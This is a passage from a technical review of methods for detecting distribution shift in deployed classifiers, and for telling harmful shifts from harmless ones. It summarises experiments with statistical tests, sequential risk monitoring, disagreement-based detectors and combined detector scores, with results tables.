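| Only one class, with medium image changes | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Strong image changes | 30% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes | 13% | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Weak image changes | 0% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Missing class | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

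Each figure comes from only 30 runs, so small differences mean little. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would also raise an alarm in one or two of 30 runs with no shift, so the test effectively failed to detect the weak noise, even with 10,000 pictures.

A calculation shows why the missing class takes so many inputs. Suppose the classifier reads digits almost perfectly and a tenth of them are 0s. If all the 0s disappear, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for the probability of "0" is about 0.10. With ten tests and a very large reference set, the gap has to exceed about 1.73/√n for n new inputs. The number needed is therefore about (1.73/gap)²:

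| 0s removed | Share of 0s that remains | Gap | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0.100 | 300 |
| Half | 5.3% | 0.047 | 1,300 |
| A tenth | 9.1% | 0.009 | 36,000 |

The experimental results fit these figures well. With 500 inputs, the softmax test detected 33% of the missing-class shifts, which is what we would expect if it found only the complete removals. With 10,000 inputs, it detected 70%, slightly more than the two thirds we would expect if it also found the half removals.

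Detectors also need more inputs when only some of the inputs have shifted. If a share b of the stream comes from a foreign source and the rest from the training distribution, the gap is b times what it would be if every input were foreign, so the number of inputs needed grows as 1/b². Detecting a shift that affects half of the inputs takes four times as many as detecting one that affects them all, and detecting a shift that affects a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

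| Share altered | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Half | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| All | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When a tenth of the pictures were altered, the softmax test needed 10,000 inputs to reach 66%, about the same as it reached with 100 inputs when all were altered. The match must be partly luck, because the averages cover ten very different shifts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an outlier detector may work better when only a tenth of the pictures are altered.

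### What an alarm reveals about the shift

Rabanser and colleagues also used the domain classifier to investigate what had changed and whether the change mattered. The classifier ranks inputs from most to least typical of the new data.

The ranking pointed to rotated sixes as a difference between MNIST's training and test pictures. Comparing the average six in each set also showed that the test sixes were more open and better centred.

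CIFAR-10 has the same problem as MNIST. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) used a trained network to reduce each picture to four numbers and found a clear shift between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set with the same classes.

Rabanser and colleagues stress that the ranking can't show whether a given input is foreign. Some picture always ranks first, and if the stream merely contains more 1s than before, the top pictures will be ordinary 1s. The other detectors don't rank inputs at all, because they only compare whole sets. The researchers looked for the pictures whose removal would raise the p-value most, but the results were unremarkable.

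To check whether a shift is harmful, a person labels the top-ranked pictures and compares the labels with the classifier's answers. If many of the answers are wrong, the shift is probably harmful. Rabanser and colleagues report that this requires labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. They concede that assuming somebody can supply correct labels while the system is running is still a strong assumption.

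The check correctly identified medium image changes on MNIST as harmful and the difference in the sixes as harmless. But it can overestimate the drop in accuracy when few inputs have changed. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of ordinary images and 50% of altered ones, and a tenth of the images are altered. Its overall accuracy is 93%, but if the top-ranked images are all altered, the check estimates it at 50%.

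A shift can also be easy to detect but harmless. In another experiment, the reference data showed objects photographed from angles covering half of a full turn, and the new data showed the same objects from the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier did just as well on the new angles. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports a similar result for tabular data. On four datasets where accuracy had fallen too little to count as harmful, every standard detector it tested separated old from new data with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

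### A partial reproduction

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated part of the experiment using MMD and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels and on random projections. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by three to five percentage points on average, and by at most 14. They didn't repeat the softmax test or the domain classifier, so their results support the original measurements for the repeated tests but don't test the finding that softmax outputs work best.

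The results from Pullu and colleagues support the rule that the number of inputs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the share altered. When every picture was noisy, the typical p-value of the raw-pixel test fell below 0.05 with 50 pictures. When half were noisy, it took 200, four times as many, as the rule predicts. When a tenth were noisy, the rule predicts 5,000. The test failed with 1,000 and succeeded with 10,000, the next size they tried.

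They also reported results separately for the two image collections, where Rabanser and colleagues had averaged them. With 1,000 inputs, all three tests always detected the combined shifts on MNIST, but only about 60% of them on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the two Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected no adversarial shifts and MMD detected 7%. The original softmax test had detected 83% of adversarial shifts across both collections. Adversarial changes are designed to change the classifier's output while barely altering the pixels.

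### Testing inputs and labels together

Pullu and colleagues also tested for concept shift, using artificial data streams in which the rule that assigns labels changes but the distribution of inputs stays the same. Tests on single columns missed the change, except in one group of streams where a flaw in the data made it detectable. When the researchers joined each input and its label into one list of numbers, MMD and tests based on projections detected the change in every stream.

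The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test missed two of the five groups of streams, even with the labels included, because it compares one column at a time.

Pullu and colleagues suggest that in a running system the model's own output could fill the label column. The test would then miss pure concept shift, because a fixed model's outputs change only if its inputs do, so detecting that shift requires labels from another source.

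Pullu and most of the other researchers work for the online retailer Trendyol, and they also used one of its tables, which has 137.5 million rows. The table had no suitable labels, so they generated artificial ones and changed some of them. When the changes affected 5% to 10% of all labels, a fast approximation of MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the changed windows and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. This false-alarm rate may be slightly too low, because they set the threshold using some of the same unchanged windows. When the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of labels, the test was unreliable, even though each window held about 2.75 million rows.

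The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm in every window of this table, whether or not the window had changed. Some columns resembled ID numbers, and their values differed between the reference rows and every later window. More inputs can't fix this, because the reference data are unsuitable.

### What softmax outputs leave out

A good classifier discards information it doesn't need for its task, and a test on its outputs can't recover it. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) showed this with a network that recognised squares, ellipses and hearts with 100% accuracy. When they changed the size of the shapes, the test on predicted labels never detected the change, however many pictures it received. The softmax test detected only some of the changes, and only in large batches.

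They then trained a second network to predict the size, rotation and position of each shape as well. Tests on these outputs detected the changes and correctly ranked which property had changed most. Whoever builds such a detector has to decide in advance which properties matter and label them in the training data.

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, looked inside the classifier for information missing from its output probabilities. For each input, they multiplied every value entering a chosen layer by the weights applied to it, which produced a grid of numbers. They averaged these grids for each class in the training data and measured how far a new input's grid was from each average. With ten classes, this gives ten distances per input, and they ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on these distances instead of on the ten probabilities.

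Arnal and colleagues' method detected 40.7% of shifts with 100 inputs, compared with 24.7% for the softmax test, averaged over several image collections with noise, blur and image changes. With 1,000 inputs, the figures were 80.4% and 59.2%. The difference was largest for blur. When they strongly blurred half of the MNIST digits, their method detected the shift in 92.4% of samples of 100, while the softmax test detected it in 5.3%, about as often as it would raise an alarm by chance.

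The advantage depends on the layer. On a collection of clothing pictures, the last layer averaged 44.9%, slightly worse than the softmax test's 46.2%, while the third layer from the end averaged 53.7%. As with Guglielmo and Masana's single-input scores, someone has to choose the layer in advance. Arnal and colleagues expected no improvement for label shift, because the classifier's outputs already summarise its information about the labels, and they found none.

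Roschewitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with medical images. The softmax test was clearly best at detecting a change in how common a disease was, but it mostly missed changes in the proportion of women. The best features for detecting those changes came from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels. They detected 85% of the changes on average with 250 chest X-rays, and all of them with 1,000. Networks trained to recognise classes did worse, missing a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% even in large samples.

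A self-supervised network trained only on ordinary photographs sometimes detected shift better than one trained on the kind of medical scan being tested. For retinal images, RetFound, a large model pretrained on many such images, had no significant advantage over smaller self-supervised networks.

### Combining detectors

Since nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur, one solution is to run two complementary tests. Roschewitz and colleagues combined the softmax test with MMD on self-supervised features and applied a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values. With 1,000 images, the pair detected nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

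Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, tested the same idea on 21 tabular datasets with ten kinds of shift. Their accuracy figures include ten cases with a shift for every one without, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 9%.

| Detector | 10 inputs | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax test | 11% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| Separate tests on the input features | 10% | 45% | 65% | 75% |
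| Domain classifier | 10% | 44% | 64% | 71% |
| Softmax and feature tests combined, with adjusted limits | 22% | 54% | 73% | 83% |

On these tables, the softmax test performed worst of the three single methods, probably because most of the tables had far fewer columns than a picture has pixels, so the features needed less reduction. The softmax test still did better than the others when class frequencies changed. With 1,000 inputs, it detected 23% of the shifts in which part of the largest class was missing, compared with 11% for the feature tests and none for the domain classifier.

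Some of the combined detector's lead comes from its adjusted limits. With two classes, one probability is always 1 minus the other, so Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the two give the same result. The Bonferroni correction still halves the limit to 0.025, which makes the test stricter than necessary. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead split the reference data at random 100 times, ran the test on each split and chose the limit that would give false alarms on 5% of the splits. For two-class datasets the average limit was 0.089. This adjustment also improved single detectors.

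However, adding more numbers to a test can make it perform worse. Arnal and colleagues combined their ten distances and the ten probabilities in one test and got unimpressive results, which they attribute to the stricter correction.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also confirmed that shift detection gets worse when the classifier is less accurate. When they replaced some of the classifier's predictions with random ones, the softmax test detected fewer shifts, with the largest drop for shifts that were already hard to detect.

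### From 16 inputs to 4,000

Very small windows of inputs can be enough to detect a shift when all the inputs change at once. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and then switched to another, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions instead of taking only the largest gap, detected the change in most windows of 16. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger windows. Almansour and Tonguz counted only shifted windows, so these detection rates don't show how often each test would raise a false alarm.

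Rabanser and colleagues left language to future work, and the evidence on text is still thin. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence, using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare how uncertain language models were at each token (a word or part of one) in two groups of generated text. The tests covered 80 combinations of model and dataset, with 50 to 10,000 tokens per group, and 65% of them found a significant difference. The median gap was 0.10, which takes about 370 independent tokens per group to reach significance. However, tokens from the same text aren't independent, and some combinations showed no reliable difference even with 10,000 tokens per group.

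The largest numbers of inputs come from a hospital group in Ontario. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays to test a detector that combined the classifier's outputs with features from an autoencoder. They increased the proportion of men by up to 50%. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 only when the increase reached 40%.

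Roschewitz and colleagues needed far fewer X-rays to detect changes in the sex ratio. The two studies used different images and different amounts of change, so it's unclear exactly how much of the difference is due to the self-supervised features. But in Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison, the choice of features alone could determine whether a test detected the shift.

Sensitivity also depended on which patient group increased. With 4,000 images, Kore and colleagues' detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, who made up 6% of the total, but detected an increase in patients over 65, who made up 62%, only when it reached 30%. This resembles Koch and colleagues' finding that shifts towards rare groups are easier to detect. However, the detector picked up an increase in inpatients (57% of the total) more easily than one in outpatients (19%), and Kore and colleagues could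 not explain why.

A large radiology provider may take days to collect 4,000 X-rays and a small one may take months, so the alarm may come too late for doctors to act on it.

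## How can a running system tell a harmful shift from a harmless one?

The comparisons of shift detectors measure how often a single test on one window succeeds. A running system repeats its test, and each repetition can raise another false alarm. If a daily test has a false alarm rate of 5% and its results are independent from day to day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days without a shift is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

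A second problem is that, with enough data, a sensitive test will detect almost any difference between p and q, however little it affects the classifier. Suppose the share of 1s in a stream of digits rises from 10% to 10.1%. In a million pictures, the standard error of that share is 0.03 percentage points, so the rise is 3.3 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce only about once in a thousand times. The alarm would be correct, but nobody would have any reason to act on it.

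### Correcting for repeated tests

The Bonferroni correction also works for repeated tests, but a system that runs indefinitely needs limits that add up to 5% over an endless series. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried two such series. One halves the limit with every test, and the other divides the first test's limit of about 3% by the square of the test's number, which gives about 0.003% for the thirtieth test. In their simulations, both corrections had much less power than a method designed for continuous use.

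The Bonferroni correction is too strict here because successive tests overlap. Each test uses all the data collected so far, so its false alarms tend to coincide with those of the previous test. The correction doesn't account for this overlap when it divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the tests.

### Tests that work like bets

A sequential test stays valid however often someone checks the result. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bets must not increase the stake on average if the hypothesis is true.

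The earlier example, in which the share of elderly patients rises from 50% to 70%, supplies a suitable bet. Each elderly patient multiplies the stake by 1.4 and each younger one multiplies it by 0.6. If half of the patients are still elderly, the average multiplier is

0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1

and the gambler gains nothing on average. If 70% are elderly, the stake tends to grow, and it reaches 20 after about 40 patients on average.

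Ville's inequality turns the bet into a test. If the stake can't grow on average, then

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the system raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. The inequality holds because, if a gambler always stopped at 20 and had more than a 5% chance of getting there, they would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, and the bets can't raise the average above 1. The total chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is therefore at most 5%, even if an operator checks the stake after every patient.

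This bet requires a guess about what will change. A conformal test martingale is more general. It ranks each new labelled input by how well it fits with the earlier ones, and bets that the ranks will stop being random. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one on simulated streams in which the mix of two classes changed. When the shift was present from the first input, the stake never grew, because nothing changed within the stream. When 100 ordinary inputs came first, most runs still missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

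The stakes also looked much the same for slow, harmless drift as for slow, harmful drift. A better betting strategy might detect changes sooner, but a bet against every kind of change isn't designed to ignore the harmless ones.

### Has the error rate risen too far?

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore replace the question "has the distribution changed?" with "has the risk risen by more than a stated tolerance?" The risk R is the classifier's average loss, which in the simplest case is its error rate. The null hypothesis becomes

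H₀: R(deployment) ≤ R(reference) + ε

where ε is the tolerance. A shift that keeps the error rate within the tolerance satisfies this hypothesis, so more data don't make an alarm more likely. The definition measures harm by the loss itself, whereas some other tests for harmful shift rely on outlier scores.

A simplified bet illustrates the method. Suppose the classifier's error rate used to be 5% and a rise of up to five percentage points is acceptable, so the limit is 10%. Someone labels every new input. The stake doubles when the classifier is wrong and shrinks to 8/9 of its value when the classifier is right. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. At any lower rate it is below 1, so the stake shrinks over time, however much the inputs have changed.

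If the error rate rises to 20%, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 labelled inputs. If it rises only to 15%, even the best bet of this kind needs about 250 inputs to reach 20. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the loss has risen.

In practice the old error rate is itself an estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this with two bounds:

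1. From labelled reference data, they calculate U, an upper bound on the reference risk.
2. After each new label, they update L, a lower bound on the risk in deployment. Its guarantee covers all points in time at once, like that of Ville's inequality.
3. The system raises an alarm when L > U + ε.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5% if U has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high. In simulations with 1,000 reference inputs, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. With that margin, a measured error rate of 5% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm goes off only when L exceeds 12.5%. The system can therefore miss a shift that raises the error rate by only slightly more than the tolerance.

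The guarantee also covers distributions that drift gradually, but L then refers to the average risk since monitoring began, so earlier good results dilute recent bad ones. If the classifier has an error rate of 5% on its first 1,000 inputs and 25% from then on, its average error rate passes 10% only after another 333 inputs.

A system can avoid the dilution by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test fires, but this weakens the guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the limit on each test's false alarm probability. For δ = 5% that is 20 steps, so δ has to be much smaller.

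### Which visible changes do harm?

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on MNIST digits that were blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line. They counted a shift as harmful if it raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points. In 50 runs for each condition, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest of the three changes to a person.

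One experiment on CIFAR-10 monitored a classifier that gives a set of possible labels, designed to include the right one for 90% of the pictures. The experiment added three strengths of fog and counted a drop of more than five points in that rate as harmful. Only the thickest fog consistently caused such a drop. The fog did less damage when the classifier was allowed to give larger sets, so the same change in the pictures can be harmful to one system and acceptable for another.

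The method needs correct labels for at least some new inputs. Rabanser and colleagues' check for harm also needs them, though only for a few top-ranked inputs after an alarm. Labels may arrive late, which delays the alarm. They should also come from a representative sample. If doctors confirm the diagnosis only for patients whom the classifier calls ill, the system gets no labels for the ill patients it misses.

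### A few real labels and many model-made ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the need for labels with a helper model. At each step, the system receives a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones, and the helper labels all of them. The helper's labels give an apparent error rate, which is how often the deployed classifier disagrees with the helper. The real labels then correct it:

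estimated error rate = apparent rate on unlabelled inputs + (true rate on labelled inputs − apparent rate on labelled inputs)

Suppose 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled pictures have arrived. The classifier disagrees with the helper on 18% of the unlabelled pictures. Among the labelled pictures, it is wrong on 14 but disagrees with the helper on 17, so the disagreement rate overstates the error rate by three percentage points. The estimated error rate is therefore 18 − 3 = 15%.

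The 100 labels alone would give an estimate of 14%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Combining the two sources can give a more precise estimate. If the helper misjudges the classifier's answer on only five of the 100 pictures, the correction varies little, and the combined estimate has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

A bad helper doesn't bias the result, because on average its mistakes affect both apparent rates equally and cancel out. This does require the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step to come from the same distribution. But a bad helper can add noise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply both apparent rates by a weight η:

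η = Cov(true loss, apparent loss) / ((1 + n/N) Var(apparent loss))

Here n is the number of labelled inputs and N is the number of unlabelled inputs. In the example, η is about 0.7. If the apparent loss carries no information about the true loss, η is zero and the loss estimate uses only the real labels. The system estimates η from the previous 60 steps, never from the current step, because choosing η after seeing the current data could bias the loss estimate.

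The estimates then replace the error rates in Podkopaev and Ramdas' method. The limit on false alarms still holds, regardless of the helper's quality.

In the experiments, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. The table shows roughly when the average risk passed the tolerance and when each method raised an alarm:

| Task | Tolerance passed | Alarm with helper | Alarm with labels only |
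|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Questions to a language model that suddenly get harder | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The helper saved 30 to 40 steps, which is useful, but most of the delay remains. One reason is that subtracting one rate from another widens the range of possible estimates, so the lower bound has to be lower. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster only if the reduction in noise outweighs this effect. They also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay both methods.

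The alarm came sooner with a better helper. On the language-model task, it took 509 steps on average with a small open model as the helper and 450 with GPT-4.1. Fixing η at 1 instead of adjusting it delayed these alarms by 19 and 11 steps, respectively.

The deployed classifier can serve as its own helper. It never disagrees with its own labels, so an error count would always be zero, but a loss based on its probabilities is still informative. On the photographs, this approach raised the alarm at step 760 instead of step 790.

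### What inputs alone cannot reveal

The error rate of a classifier f in deployment is

error rate = Σ q(x) × q(y ≠ f(x) | x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Unlabelled data reveal the first factor, which is how common each input is. They contain no information about the second, which is how often the classifier's answer to that input is wrong.

Concept shift changes the probability of each label given the input, but not the distribution of the inputs. For example, a line with a long upstroke means 1 in one country and 7 in another. A monitor without new labels can't detect this change from the inputs alone, so it has to assume something about how labels depend on inputs.

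*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) concludes that covariate shift is the only kind of shift anyone can identify without labels. That is slightly too strong, because Lipton and colleagues' method can identify a label shift if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, though this too is an assumption about the missing labels.

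Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a monitor based on a different assumption. The monitor flags inputs using a stand-in for the loss, such as the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose it flags 12 of every 100 reference inputs, and the classifier was right about 5 of those 12. If it later flags 25 of every 100 inputs, the estimated error rate is at least 25% − 5% = 20%.

This holds only if any increase in wrongly flagged answers is no larger than the share of errors that the monitor misses. Blur that made the classifier less confident but no less accurate could break this condition, and checking the condition requires labels. In the photograph experiment, this monitor never raised an alarm.

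### Classifiers trained to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues' method, Detectron, tests whether the training data determine the answers to the new inputs. It trains a second classifier to label the training data correctly but contradict the deployed classifier on the new batch. This is difficult when the new inputs are familiar, because any classifier that fits the training data will give much the same answers. The second classifier can disagree more often on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain its answers less.

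The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier of the same type as the deployed one on the original data, and reward it for giving any label except the deployed classifier's on the new batch. The reward for contradicting the whole batch is smaller than that for getting one more training example right.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat this up to five times.
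3. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one of these classifiers disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of ordinary inputs, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than 95% of theirs.

A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities instead of counting disagreements. The table gives the share of shifted batches that this version detected with 10, 20 and 50 inputs:

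| Shift | Detectron | Softmax test | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 35% / 56% / 92% | 7% / 5% / 12% | 3% / 4% / 4% |
| Biopsies from different hospitals | 97% / 100% / 100% | 16% / 38% / 87% | 11% / 59% / 59% |
| Heart patients from different health systems | 45% / 88% / 100% | 13% / 22% / 46% | 15% / 51% / 98% |

Detectron is much more sensitive with small batches, partly because, unlike a domain classifier, it can use the whole batch for training. However, each check requires training several classifiers.

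All three shifts lowered the classifier's accuracy, so these results don't show how often Detectron would ignore a harmless shift. There is some evidence that disagreement is linked to errors. As Ginsberg and colleagues removed the pictures on which the classifiers disagreed, the deployed classifier's accuracy on the rest rose.

Detectron relies on two assumptions instead of labels. The right label for each input must stay the same, and the deployed classifier must be unreliable mainly where an equally good classifier could give another answer. The second assumption can fail in two ways. The deployed classifier may be right about an unfamiliar input even though the training data would have allowed a different answer, or all the classifiers may make the same mistake because they rely on the same misleading feature. Ginsberg and colleagues accept that Detectron can miss harmful shifts depending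 on the type of model.

### Harm detection for tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN or TabICL, learns from millions of artificial tables. It can then classify the rows of a new table without retraining, by taking the labelled rows as part of its input. Detectron's approach of training further copies would therefore take a lot of compute. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes CALD, a version that needs less compute because it briefly adjusts only the last part of the model.

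The adjustment trains the model to classify a small set of labelled reference rows correctly and to contradict its own predictions on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the reference rows, these goals conflict and the loss on the reference rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can do both and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs with ordinary batches.

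The study tested CALD on 14 shifts and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points. Averaging its results with equal weight for each shift gives the following picture:

| Method | Alarms on the 7 harmful shifts | Silence on the 7 harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Top softmax probability | 95% | 45% |
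| Softmax test | 88% | 47% |
| MMD | 94% | 17% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best combination in the table, though it is only moderately better than the top probability, which requires no adjustment of the model. With TabPFN, it has no clear advantage. These results are averages, and performance varies widely between datasets. On a dataset of incomes, the shift made the model 9.4 points more accurate, and CALD never raised an alarm, while 12 of the 15 other methods almost always did. But on a dataset of bank customers, CALD almost always raised an alarm although accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points.

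The theory behind CALD covers only very severe shifts, and the condition it relies on failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The limit on false alarms has better support, but it applies only if the settings are fixed in advance. For the main results, however, the researchers chose the learning rate using known examples of shifted data. A fixed rate detected shifts about as well on average.

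CALD assumes that the right label for each input stays the same and that the model is probably wrong on an unusual batch. The study proves that no monitor of this kind can match harm perfectly. Suppose a digit classifier is wrong only on scrawls, which make up 5% of its inputs. If neat 1s replace many of the neat 7s, the inputs change a lot but the error rate stays at 5%. If scrawls rise to 15%, the inputs change less, but the error rate triples. Harm depends only on how many inputs the classifier gets wrong, and the new inputs don't include that information.

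### Replaying a change on old data

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm by imitating the observed change on old labelled data. Its main example is a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. The service may record less listening because customers are listening less, or because a database fault replaces some figures with zeros.

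These two causes can produce identical inputs but different amounts of harm. Suppose 80% of customers are active and 90% of them stay, while 60% of the inactive ones leave. The model predicts that active customers will stay and inactive ones will leave, so it is right 84% of the time. Now the records show only 50% as active:

| Cause | How the model does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of customers have really become inactive | Right about 90% of active and 60% of inactive customers | 75% |
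| A fault records 30% of customers as inactive although they are active | Right about only 10% of the customers affected | 60% |

The records look the same in both rows, so no statistical test on them can tell the causes apart. Leest and colleagues use extra information from the data pipeline, such as a note that the system failed to find a customer's record, or the age of a stored figure. They then:

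1. introduce the same faults into the old data at the same rate;
2. reweight the old customers so that the columns unaffected by the faults have the same distribution as today;
3. run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

In the main tests, the researchers introduced faults into real datasets and assumed that the monitor knew what they were. This is how far the estimated accuracy was from the true one, in percentage points, when the faults caused missing values:

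| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Imitate faults only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tabular datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Cancelled subscriptions | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but not on every measure. It also did worse when the monitor had information about only some of the faults.

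Rerunning the test with one fault removed gives an estimate of how much repairing that fault would help. In one week of a simulated deployment, many customers' profile data were missing, but restoring them would have made little difference. An error in how the system recorded payment methods mattered more. In another week, updating out-of-date listening figures would have lowered the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

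Instead of using new labels, the method assumes that the monitor has correctly identified the faults and that customers who match on the unaffected columns still behave as they used to. In the simulated deployment, the estimate left something out and missed a sharp fall in the model's performance in the eighth week. The fall was present even in the original data, without artificial faults, and coincided with cancellations nearly doubling from one week to the next. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. The labels needed to measure the fall would have taken 37 days to arrive.

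## Can one kind of detector do the other's work?

A single-input detector can also detect shift, with little overhead, if the system stores its scores and compares a window of them with scores from reference data.

In Koch and colleagues' experiment with a stream of familiar 5s, ODIN rejected hardly any of the 5s, but its stored scores could still have revealed the shift. Its AUROC was 0.44, so on average a 5 looked more foreign than only 44% of ordinary digits. For ordinary digits that share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. In a window of 100 pictures the standard error is 2.9 points, so 44% is about two standard errors below that average. A test on the stored scores would detect the 5s about half the time with 100 pictures and nearly always with 400. The test would have to be two-sided, because the 5s looked less foreign than usual.

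### Combining many scores

Dadalto and colleagues pool scores across detectors as well as across inputs. Raw scores have different scales, so their method first converts each one into a rank:

1. For each detector, find the share of reference inputs whose confidence score is no higher than the new input's. This share is the input's p-value. A p-value of 0.04 means that only 4% of ordinary inputs scored as low.
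2. Combine the p-values from k detectors with Fisher's method: S = −2 (ln p₁ + … + ln p_k).
3. Correct for the fact that detectors tend to agree.
4. To test a window, compare its values of S with those of the reference inputs, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

Suppose two detectors give an input p-values of 0.04 and 0.05, so that S = 12.4. If the detectors were independent, an ordinary input would reach that value only 1.4% of the time, which makes the evidence look stronger than either p-value. But if the two nearly always agree, the second adds almost nothing. The correction, which Brown proposed in 1975, replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one:

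S ~ c × χ²(k′), where c = Var(S) / (2 × mean of S) and k′ = 2 × (mean of S)² / Var(S)

For two independent detectors, S has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so c = 1 and k′ = 4. If the detectors always agree, the variance is 16, so c = 2 and k′ = 2. The probability is then 4.5%, between the two original p-values, as it should be. The correction doesn't change the order of the inputs, so it doesn't affect the AUROC, but it helps set a threshold.

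Dadalto and colleagues combined 14 detectors on ResNet-50. They tested single images from eight foreign datasets and windows of three images. The windows contained either new classes or known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as cartoons and origami. These are the AUROCs:

| Method | Single images, average | Single images, worst dataset | Windows, new classes | Windows, unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
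| All 14 combined | 0.898 | 0.758 | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| MaxCos, the best single detector on average | 0.884 | 0.696 | 0.955 | 0.922 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.835 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.836 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.776 | 0.712 |
| GradN, based on gradients | 0.826 | 0.633 | 0.674 | 0.497 |

The combination's main benefit is that it never fails badly, whereas MaxCos is excellent on textures but poor on the hardest dataset. Simply averaging the 14 standardised scores gave 0.893 on single images, so most of the gain comes from using many detectors rather than from the formula used to combine them.

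With windows of eight images, the combined score perfectly separated fully foreign windows from ordinary ones. But GradN did worse on windows of three than on single images. A likely reason is that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the size of a difference but not its direction. Three images with unusually high confidence can produce as large a gap as three with unusually low confidence, although only low confidence suggests foreign inputs.

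In another experiment, Dadalto and colleagues corrupted a stream of images more and more heavily and averaged the scores over the latest 64 images. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the average of the combined score had a correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's accuracy, which the detector wasn't given. The plain top probability did equally well. But the corruption only got worse, so any score that reacts to it would follow accuracy fairly closely, and the result doesn't show that the scores can be used to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

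### Ten thresholds instead of one average

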